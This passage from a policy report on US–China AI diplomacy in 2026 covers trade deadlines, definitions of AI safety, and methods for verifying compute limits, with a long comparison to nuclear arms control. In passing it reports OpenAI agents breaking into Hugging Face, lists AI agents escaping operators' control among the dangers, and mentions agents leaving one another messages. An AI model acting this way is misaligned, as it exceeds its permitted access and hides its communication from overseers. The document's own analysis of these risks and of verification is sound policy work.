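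Espionage limits how deeply the two governments can cooperate more than whether they can cooperate at all. They can talk and notify each other despite a good deal of suspicion, if the messages stay short. But shared testing would need engineers from both countries to discuss details, and inspections would bring foreigners close to the systems each government most wants to protect.

### Trade, two leaders and the next election

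The link to trade makes the relationship subject to trade deadlines. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and other critical minerals to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The wider trade truce ends in January. If either lapses amid a dispute, the same officials who handle AI will be fighting over tariffs.

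Linking AI to other issues can also help. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two governments might start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to build trust for harder subjects. That seems plausible for AI alerts, which require little from either side. It seems less plausible for limits on AI capability, because a government that thinks its survival is at stake will not accept them in exchange for farm trade.

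Much of this depends for now on the personal rapport between Xi and Trump. Xi went to the airport in Shenzhen to meet Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and Trump told him there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option", because officials in Beijing see the latest chip rules as the work of a divided administration and hope he will restrain it.

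Rapport lets two leaders agree quickly and overrule reluctant officials. But it gives officials little to work from, especially when Trump's position changes as much as it did between September and November. It also can't outlast Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. The Geneva talks of 2024 lasted one session and did not continue under the next president.

After the US elections, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, Vesti reported in *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите* (2026). Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that Trump's conduct in Shenzhen showed no change in his basic approach to China. A Democratic Congress could help cooperation by requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, which would give the US government information to share with China through the channel. It could also restrict contact with China. Congress's choice will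 matter more than the friendly tone in Shenzhen, because a law would remain in force after Trump left office unless Congress repealed it.

### What counts as AI safety?

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Chen Yixin's list of dangers shows how broadly it can be applied. Both governments worry about sabotage of critical infrastructure, but Beijing treats a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party as a security problem, while Washington considers it ordinary speech. American officials also have political demands of their own, such as the executive order against "woke AI" that the Center for American Progress cites.

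If the talks covered AI safety in general, each side could fill the agenda with topics the other would never accept. The talks avoid most of this problem because they are limited to a few physical dangers, such as hacked power grids, engineered pathogens and AI agents that escape their operators' control. This is the easiest obstacle to avoid through careful drafting. It would return if the two countries tried to grade risks on a common scale, because they would have to decide whether to include political content.

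The American definition is unsettled too. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard. That definition could help determine which incidents qualify for an alert.

### Has the relationship reached its limit?

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said at a panel discussion reported by VOA that the modest results of the September summit could already be close to the most that current relations allow. China is behind the United States in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to keep going and gives the United States a reason not to share what it has.

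Events over the following two months mostly support McGuire's judgment. The leaders met again without publishing a text on AI safeguards, and the one larger result, the understanding about humans in military decisions, still rests on Bessent's account. But McGuire was judging the relationship as it stood, and a frightening incident could change it faster than diplomacy has. The break-in at Hugging Face helped turn Amodei from an opponent of slowing down into an advocate of it.

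McGuire still thinks the talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that each country start by explaining which AI dangers it takes seriously and what it can do about them within its own system. This is a modest first task, and the disputes over chips and Taiwan need not prevent it.

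## Could either side check that the other keeps an agreement?

Talks and incident alerts need little checking. A promise to hold back needs more, because a country that stays careful while its rival rushes can end up worse off than if both had rushed, as in the earlier game. Most limits cannot yet be checked reliably. Researchers think reliable checks on large data centres could exist within a few years, but they are much less hopeful about checks on weapons.

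### What an inspection gives away

Rivals rarely agree to build fewer weapons, though they spend heavily on them to reach outcomes they could have negotiated for less. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Inspections could calm that fear, so Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider the explanation incomplete. They argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war.

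Their model shows how good the checking has to be. One state can arm in secret while the other watches. In a given period, secret arming succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the watcher notices the attempt with probability τ. Trying costs *k*, success brings the cheat a gain *G*, and the deal saves the two sides *S* in total by sparing them an arms race or a war. In slightly simplified form, a deal can hold only if

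[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the chance that the cheating is discovered, multiplied by the most the cheater could lose if the deal ended. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

With the invented values λ = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1, the temptation to cheat is worth 4. If spies notice one attempt in five, cheating puts only 2.8 at risk, so the deal fails. If inspectors notice half of all attempts, cheating puts 5.5 at risk, so the deal can hold. But if *G* were 120, the temptation would be 11, and even certain detection would put only 10 at risk. A government that expected superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage could be in that position. The other side would then have to notice cheating before it had much chance to succeed.

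Inspections raise τ, but they can also make the inspected state less safe. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections of its weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. The obstruction kept the inspections from reassuring other governments, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on arms without them. The most successful agreement of that period covered only the largest warships, which each navy could monitor through spies.

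AI companies have at least as much to hide. An inspector who could read a laboratory's training code could take its methods home, and American officials already accuse Chinese companies of copying. A detailed map of the other country's data centres would also help anyone planning the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe to choose targets.

The problem is worse when civilian and military uses look alike. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, call the ease of telling them apart "distinguishability". A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. AI uses are even harder to tell apart, because the same chips can run a customer-service agent or plan an air raid. To find out which, an inspector must look at the software and data that the operator most wants to keep secret.

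### Why proposals start from compute

Proposals for checking AI agreements start from compute because chips are physical objects with few makers, which is also why export controls start there. Only three companies, for instance, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that inspectors can measure computation, so a rule can specify an amount.

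Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A current chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The largest permitted training run would take one chip about 2.9 million days. To finish in 90 days, a company would need about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would draw about 45 megawatts (MW).

Training methods also improve. If the computation needed for the same result fell to a third each year, a company using the same kind of chip would need much less equipment:

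| Years after the agreement | FLOP for the same result | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 400 | 0.6 MW |

A company willing to wait 180 days could use half as many chips as each row lists. The threefold rate is an assumption, but a slower rate would only delay the problem.

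A fixed limit therefore weakens each year. After two years, a company could stay under 10²⁶ FLOP and train a model that would have needed nine times as much compute when the two countries signed. The countries would have to lower the limit to about 10²⁵ FLOP to keep the original level of ability out of reach, and inspectors would have to find much smaller sites.

European regulators, by contrast, face pressure to raise their threshold. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari notes that the computation used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, and that some researchers want to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. A threshold has to rise as companies use more computation if it is meant to single out the largest models, but it has to fall if it is meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach. If negotiators did not agree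 on which purpose they wanted it to serve, they could end up arguing over the number every year.

Developers can also make a model more capable without breaking a limit on its training, for example by distilling a larger model into it or letting it compute for longer before it answers.

### Finding the chips

To check a limit, a government would need to know where the other country's chips are and how they are being used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, proposes six largely independent layers of checks. A country that cheated would have to evade all of them. If three independent methods each had an even chance of exposing a violation, it would escape detection only one time in eight. But the layers do not all detect the same violations. For example, a monitoring device in a declared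 data centre gives no information about a secret one.

**Chip registers** would record each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre, so that inspectors could notice if some went missing. No such international register exists, though Ansari thinks governments could create one without new research. Smugglers could divert chips on the way, but the chips already sold are a larger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Public sources link 15.7 million of them to particular companies. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. If those were like the chips in the example, they would be enough for about thirty simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

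A register also shows only where a chip should be. To check where it is, a server can send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near the server. Some existing chips could support this with new software. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The register would need to include Huawei's chips too, so Beijing would probably have to let foreigners check the output of Chinese factories.

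Satellite images can already reveal large data centres without any government's permission, mainly by showing their cooling equipment. A centre with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 MW and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its fairly small building. A centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size.

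Analysts could therefore expect to find the 45 MW site in the example if nobody had tried to hide it. Two years later, a site would need only 5 MW to produce the same result, and analysts might well miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the necessary computation shrinks, finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail.

**Electricity records** can help inspectors find data centres, which draw steady power day and night. Inspectors would need cooperation from the other country's power companies, and cryptocurrency mines and some factories show the same pattern. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW, so inspectors would have many more sites to check if they included smaller ones. They also could not tell from power use alone whether a computer was training an AI model or simulating the climate.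 Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

A government could hide larger sites from these methods if it tried to. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest of these would be difficult to hide. But their 10 MW figure comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

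### Checking what the chips do

After finding a data centre, inspectors still have to learn what it is computing. The most direct way would be to build a counter into each chip. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and someone who controlled the chip's basic software might be able to interfere with them. Researchers have proposed versions that are harder to tamper with, which would record how much work a chip did and shut it down when it reached a set limit or its licence expired, but they have not built a working prototype.

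Beijing would also have to trust that a chip designed in California had no hidden functions, and Washington would have to trust the same of one designed by Huawei. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, point out that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. If chips had a built-in off-switch, whoever issued the licences could also turn off another country's AI. Ansari expects many states to refuse, and suggests a less demanding standard, under which the hardware should reliably show signs of tampering even if it cannot prevent it.

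**Network monitoring** requires less trust in the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. For each piece of traffic, it would compute a hash, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data.

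Later, the inspectors would choose some hashes at random. The operator would have to send the data behind those hashes to a secure facility, where computers would test whether it matched the hashes and the work the operator had declared. No inspector would read the data. The operator could monitor the line carrying the hashes to make sure nothing else leaked out.

Choosing records at random makes this practical. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* checks have a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of finding at least one false record. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one, regardless of how many records there are.

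The device, which is so far only a design, would catch forbidden results as they left the building but would not directly prevent the forbidden work. A company could train a model in secret and use it inside the same data centre, perhaps to do more AI research. Cankaya and colleagues plan to cover this gap with more devices on the internal network. Inspectors would also have to make sure that no hidden cable or radio link bypassed the monitored connections.

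**Recomputing samples of training** tests whether a developer has told the truth about a model. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records the data used in between. An inspector picks one interval, repeats the training from the first copy and checks whether the result matches the second. If the developer had falsified the records for one interval in a hundred, and repeating a falsified interval always exposed it, repeating 300 intervals chosen at random would have a 95% chance of catching the developer.

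Repeating a large computation does not always give exactly the same result, so inspectors would have to accept small differences. A dishonest developer could try to exploit that margin or prepare data designed to pass the test. Inspectors would also learn nothing about training the developer had not declared. Baker and colleagues therefore propose adding power meters and other sensors to estimate the total amount of work the chips had done. If a cluster had worked for 90 days and the developer could account for only 60, inspectors would want to know about the other 30. Violations smaller than the measurement error could still go undetected.

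The repeated training would have to take place somewhere both governments trusted. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two governments would build and guard together, where neither could read the other's data. The developer would be sending its most valuable property there, so one security failure could end the arrangement. The data centre's location could also matter, since the host country might seize it if the agreement collapsed.

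Engineers have begun to test parts of this. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network monitoring and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has installed its tools in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to break them and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo builds this equipment, so it has a reason to be optimistic about it. Checking one rack is also much easier than checking a 32,000-chip cluster whose owner is trying to cheat.

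### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

Human inspectors could start work without any new technology. They could count the chips in a declared data centre, look for undeclared cables and confirm that particular machines were switched off. A promise to keep certain chips off would be among the easiest to check, because inspectors would not need to know what software the machines had been running. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests placing full-time auditors inside AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at nuclear power plants since 1978. Governments could also agree to inspections at short notice. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets its members demand one at any facility in another member state, though none ever has.

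An inspector cannot tell by looking at chips whether they are training a forbidden model. Inspections also take a lot of staff time, and the host country could delay them or keep inspectors out of military sites.

Interviews and whistleblowers could expose a project that inspectors never saw. Building a frontier model takes many people, and Scher thinks that probably tens of thousands worldwide, at most, could help push the frontier forward. An agreement could protect and pay people who report violations, and offer their families asylum. The US financial regulator already pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, a total of more than $2 billion since 2010.

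A small, loyal team could still keep quiet, especially in a country that might punish their relatives. Interviewees can lie, and scientists have not established that polygraphs reliably catch them. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country could oversee an interview to prevent abuse, but this might also stop the researcher from speaking freely. American officials would probably treat a Chinese offer of money and asylum to an OpenAI engineer as an attempt to recruit a spy, unless both governments had agreed to allow such offers.

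Each government can also use its own intelligence services without the other's consent, and presumably does. But a government that learned of a violation from a spy or an intercepted message might be unable to prove it to anyone else without losing the source.

### Which promises could they check?

Harack and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid improvement in algorithms and training spread across many small sites.

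| Agreement | Could governments verify it in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
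| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

Incident alerts come closest to the first row. Neither government could prove that it had reported every incident, but one that did obvious damage in the other country would be hard to hide for long, because the victim could report it, as Hugging Face did in July. The two governments can probably accept that uncertainty.

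A **training cap** belongs with the rules for data centres, and how hard it is to check depends heavily on where it is set. Published proposals for AI treaties would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. On the figures in the example, a 90-day run needs about 320 chips at the lowest limit and about 320,000 at the highest. Inspectors could find a site with 320,000 chips quite easily, but the higher cap would permit much more capable models. The lower cap would restrict AI far more, and a violator could hide 320 chips in an ordinary office building.

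A promise to **test before release** is easier to check in some respects, because anyone can see that a company has released a model. If the weights are open, a foreign government can download them and run its own tests, though only after the release. With a closed model, it would need proof that the developer had tested the same version it released. The promise also wouldn't cover models that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

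A **ban on a military use** is much harder to check. A weapon may need only a small AI model, which would not show up in checks on large data centres, and its operators could change the software after an inspection. Armed forces are also especially unwilling to let a rival examine their equipment. The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons and Bessent's claimed understanding about military decisions are also hard to check, because a strike looks the same from outside whether or not an officer weighed the decision. For now, each side would have to rely on its spies and on the other's fear of an accident.

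Limits on **AI research** may be the hardest to check. Scher lists 28 possible ways to do so but says that some are not ready to use. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. He cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and he knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need a bigger cluster, which would be easier to find.

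### How long would the tools take?

The estimates vary mainly with how much new hardware each tool needs. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of their network device in a few months. Harack and colleagues believe governments might design and install monitoring equipment outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work, though they admit that nobody knows how hard this would be at full scale. Reliable checks on whole data centres would take a few years.

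Counters inside the chips would take longest. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, then another four years before enough data centres had the new chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If the threefold improvement in the example continued until then, which is far from certain, the result that first took 32,000 chips would take fewer than 80, and perhaps as few as five.

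Built-in counters are the tools best suited to monitoring small numbers of chips. They work chip by chip, so a smaller cluster does not weaken them as it does satellite monitoring. But older chips without counters would still exist, and the most powerful consumer graphics cards are already nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. An agreement that relied on built-in counters would need another way to deal with both.

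The estimates also assume that governments make a serious effort. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing the automated development of AI. The US and Chinese governments have shown no public sign of starting to develop such tools together. The technical studies leave much of that work to the two governments. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

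There is a case for preparing before the two governments are ready to agree. Vaynman's later research, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), suggests that a change of leader or domestic unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible. If such an opening came when Trump leaves office in January 2029, a five-year programme started then would not finish until 2034. Each government can, on its own, fund attempts to break the tools, like those by Lucid's testers, and build its AI data centres away from secret military sites, so that it could later let inspectors in without showing them anything else.

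## What does nuclear arms control show?

American and Soviet negotiators also had to work without reliable checks, and for most of the Cold War neither country let in the other's inspectors. The first and most ambitious attempt at nuclear arms control failed within a year, but the two countries still reached later agreements, some of which lasted for decades. Theirs is the richest record of arms control between enemies. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen international nuclear agreements that required verification, and only two major ones in all other fields since the Second World War.

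### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Its State Department asked a group of experts, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control the technology. The group assumed inspections alone would not be enough. It proposed that a UN authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

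Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the UN that June, made it tougher. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no Security Council veto to protect them, and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its secrets at the start, while the United States could keep its bombs until the end and withdraw before then. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, information about its uranium and about the state of its research, and that the United States was asking for both before deciding whether to go ahead.

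The Soviet counterproposal put disarmament first, requiring the United States to destroy its bombs within three months, and left each country to punish violations under its own laws. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had already decided to build a bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to attack. Many American officials wanted to keep what some called "the winning weapon" and expected their monopoly to last for years. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe rely mainly on American history because historians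 have written less about the Soviet side.

The failure weakens the case that a wide American lead in AI would get China to negotiate on American terms. The United States had the widest possible lead, a nuclear monopoly, for four years and could not turn it into an agreement. Some American generals and commentators argued instead for attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. A supporter of primacy could answer that Stalin was an unusually bad partner, and Zaidi and Dafoe do mention an earlier death for Stalin as one of the few events that might have changed the outcome. They also suggest that two equally strong powers could have found a balanced bargain more easily, which is consistent with the later agreements.

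### After Cuba: the hotline and the test ban

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct line the following June. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward". According to *Hot Line Agreements*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, Washington used the line during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean. The two countries also used the line during the 1973 war, and they modernised it three times.

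American negotiators had argued that there was no need to specify every situation in which the hotline might be used. That works when a president decides for himself that he needs to talk, but under the planned US–China channel for AI incidents, officials will have to judge whether a failure at a company is serious enough to report. A closer precedent is a US–Soviet agreement of 1971, which required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The United States and China do not have as clear an idea of what an AI incident is as the two sides in 1971 had of a detonation.

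FAS notes that the United States and China have had their own hotline agreement since April 1998. Even with the agreement in place, American officials had trouble getting their Chinese counterparts to take their calls after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001.

The test ban took much longer than the hotline. The talks began well in the summer of 1958, when scientists from both sides met in Geneva to study how to detect secret tests. They agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But they did not settle who would staff the posts or who could order an inspection, and the two governments argued about both questions for five years.

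*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how close the United States and the Soviet Union came to agreeing on inspections. The United States at first wanted 20 a year and later settled on 8 to 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5. Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman found that Britain had resisted inspections for the same reason between the world wars.

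The negotiators reached agreement by limiting which tests the treaty banned. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water because it avoided the question of inspections, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports such treaties. Each country could detect those tests from outside the other's territory. After the two sides left out underground tests, they finished negotiating in only 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

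The treaty ended most radioactive fallout, which may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. But it hardly slowed the arms race, because both countries moved their tests underground. Kennedy won over his military chiefs partly by accepting their conditions on continued testing. An AI agreement designed the same way would cover only what each government can already observe, and developers would shift their work to whatever it left out. It would still be worth having if it stopped the activity that was harming people, as the test ban did.

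Kennedy also hoped the treaty would isolate China, which was close to having a bomb, and he told his envoy to find out whether Moscow would join in action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev was not interested. China refused to sign and tested its first bomb 14 months later. France did not sign either.

### Locks on the other side's weapons

In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could set one off without a code from higher command. American officials also wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would kill Americans. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech, and American scientists privately raised the idea with Soviet colleagues.

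They shared the principle but kept the designs secret, because the designs could have helped someone defeat the locks. It is unclear how much Soviet engineers learned from them. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States gave much more help, paying for equipment to help Russia guard and transport its warheads.

The United States could share the idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspectors, and it lost little because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Some AI safety methods also carry little risk when shared. A better way to keep AI agents inside a sandbox, or to notice that they are leaving one another messages, would protect Americans if a Chinese laboratory used it. Other methods are riskier to share, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

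### Counting missiles, then inspecting them

By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and limits became easier to negotiate. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. One limited each country to 200 interceptors for shooting down missiles, a limit later reduced to 100. The other capped long-range missiles on land and at sea and included a promise to build no new silos, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

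Neither side admitted inspectors. Each watched the other with satellites and similar equipment, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide anything from it. The agreement on offensive missiles had no mechanism for dealing with violations, according to NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear dangers. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes the intensive research behind these monitoring methods, which looked for ways to verify limits without entering the other country. That is an argument for developing AI monitoring tools before there is a deal to monitor.

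Satellite images could show how many silos there were but not how many warheads each missile carried, and SALT did not limit warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union put several on each missile, so their arsenals kept growing. A limit on data centres could fail in a similar way if better algorithms let each one produce more capable AI. SALT also depended on both sides believing that, beyond a certain point, extra missiles added little security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

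Inspections began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow and began looking for ways to cut military spending. The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Banning the whole class made compliance easier to check, because even one such missile found after the deadline for destroying them would be a violation.

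FAS reports that American inspectors carried out 452 inspections. Each country also kept a permanent team at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The American team was at Votkinsk in the Urals, where workers had assembled the banned SS-20 and were still assembling the permitted SS-25. *A Status Report on INF Inspections* notes that the two missiles looked much alike from outside. The inspectors therefore needed to know enough about a missile leaving the plant to tell which kind it was, but they did not need to know its full design. Some proposals for checking AI data centres would similarly let inspectors learn what they need without reading the owner's data.

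The INF Treaty had only two parties, but many of the missiles were based in other countries. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that Washington and Moscow needed those countries' consent, above all for inspections. West Germany also agreed to destroy its own Pershing IA missiles, outside the treaty's system of checks. A US–China agreement on AI could also need the consent of other states, since US and Chinese companies use data centres in other countries.

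In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* recounts that the treaty's commission met in November 2016 without making progress and met again in December 2017. The United States withdrew in August 2019. Trump also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build missiles that the treaty denied the United States. Even without Russian cheating, a limit on two countries becomes harder to defend at home once a third starts to catch up.

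### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Ireland had been trying to prevent this since 1958. In December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution that set out the basic bargain, in which countries with the bomb would not pass it on and the others would not acquire it. Ireland had neither nuclear weapons nor a military alliance, so neither superpower could easily dismiss the proposal as a trick by its rival.

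The detailed work went to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which first met in Geneva in March 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union chaired it jointly, and each had four allies among the members, though France left its seat empty. The other eight members belonged to neither bloc: Brazil, Burma, Egypt (then the United Arab Republic), Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. In 1965 these eight persuaded the General Assembly that any treaty should balance the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states.

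The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the main text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves. In August 1967 they gave the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee identical drafts that mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. The committee's other members then had about seven months to change them.

| What non-nuclear states asked for | What they got |
|---|---|
| A duty on nuclear powers to disarm | Article VI, a promise to negotiate "in good faith", with no deadline |
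| Binding steps, such as an end to all nuclear tests | A mention of a full test ban in the preamble |
| Access to civilian nuclear technology | Article IV, which confirms their right to it and commits countries that can help to do so |
| The right to form nuclear-free regions | Article VII |
| A way to hold the nuclear powers to their promises | A review conference after five years, with more to follow if most members wanted them |
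| A promise that nuclear powers would not use the bomb against them | Nothing in the treaty, only a separate Security Council resolution on helping the victims of a nuclear attack |
| The same inspections for everyone | Compulsory inspections for non-nuclear states only |

Mexico proposed what became Article VI of the treaty. India considered the treaty so unequal that it refused to sign, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. Brazil and Burma stayed out until the 1990s. But the treaty took effect in 1970, and almost every country has since joined. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty is not the only cause, because American and Soviet protection also gave many allies less reason to build a bomb.

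The eight won as much as they did because the superpowers needed non-nuclear states to sign. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would have been pointless if only countries that already had them joined. A US–China limit on frontier AI would instead bind the two countries that already have the technology. Other states would have less leverage, unless the agreement depended on their chips, data centres or promises not to build frontier AI themselves.

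*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares nuclear, chemical and biological agreements, suggests a compromise for AI in which many countries would share control, but those with the most AI expertise would hold permanent seats or extra votes. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has a similar arrangement. It reserves seats on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology and elects other members by region.

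Many non-nuclear states eventually lost patience with the slow pace of disarmament under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July 2017, 122 of them adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons and came into force in January 2021. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined since, and none has dismantled a weapon because of the treaty. Supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons shameful to own, which could take generations.

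In the treaty that included the nuclear powers, the non-nuclear states got a vague promise on disarmament and regular chances to complain that it had not been kept. The treaty they wrote without those powers has the terms they wanted but binds no country that has nuclear weapons. An AI treaty without the United States and China could still regulate its members' own markets, but it would not cover the laboratories where most frontier models are trained.

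### China's record

China spent decades opposing treaties that would have kept it from catching up. It denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an attempt by the superpowers to keep their monopoly, and joined only in March 1992, more than 27 years after its first nuclear test. The treaty recognised it as one of five legitimate nuclear powers. In 1996 China signed a ban on all nuclear tests, two months after its last test. Like the United States, it has never ratified the ban.

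China did show restraint for much of this period. It has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it kept a small arsenal for decades without any treaty requiring it. Its arsenal has since grown: the Pentagon estimated it in the low 200s of warheads in 2020, while The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) gives more than 600. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000.

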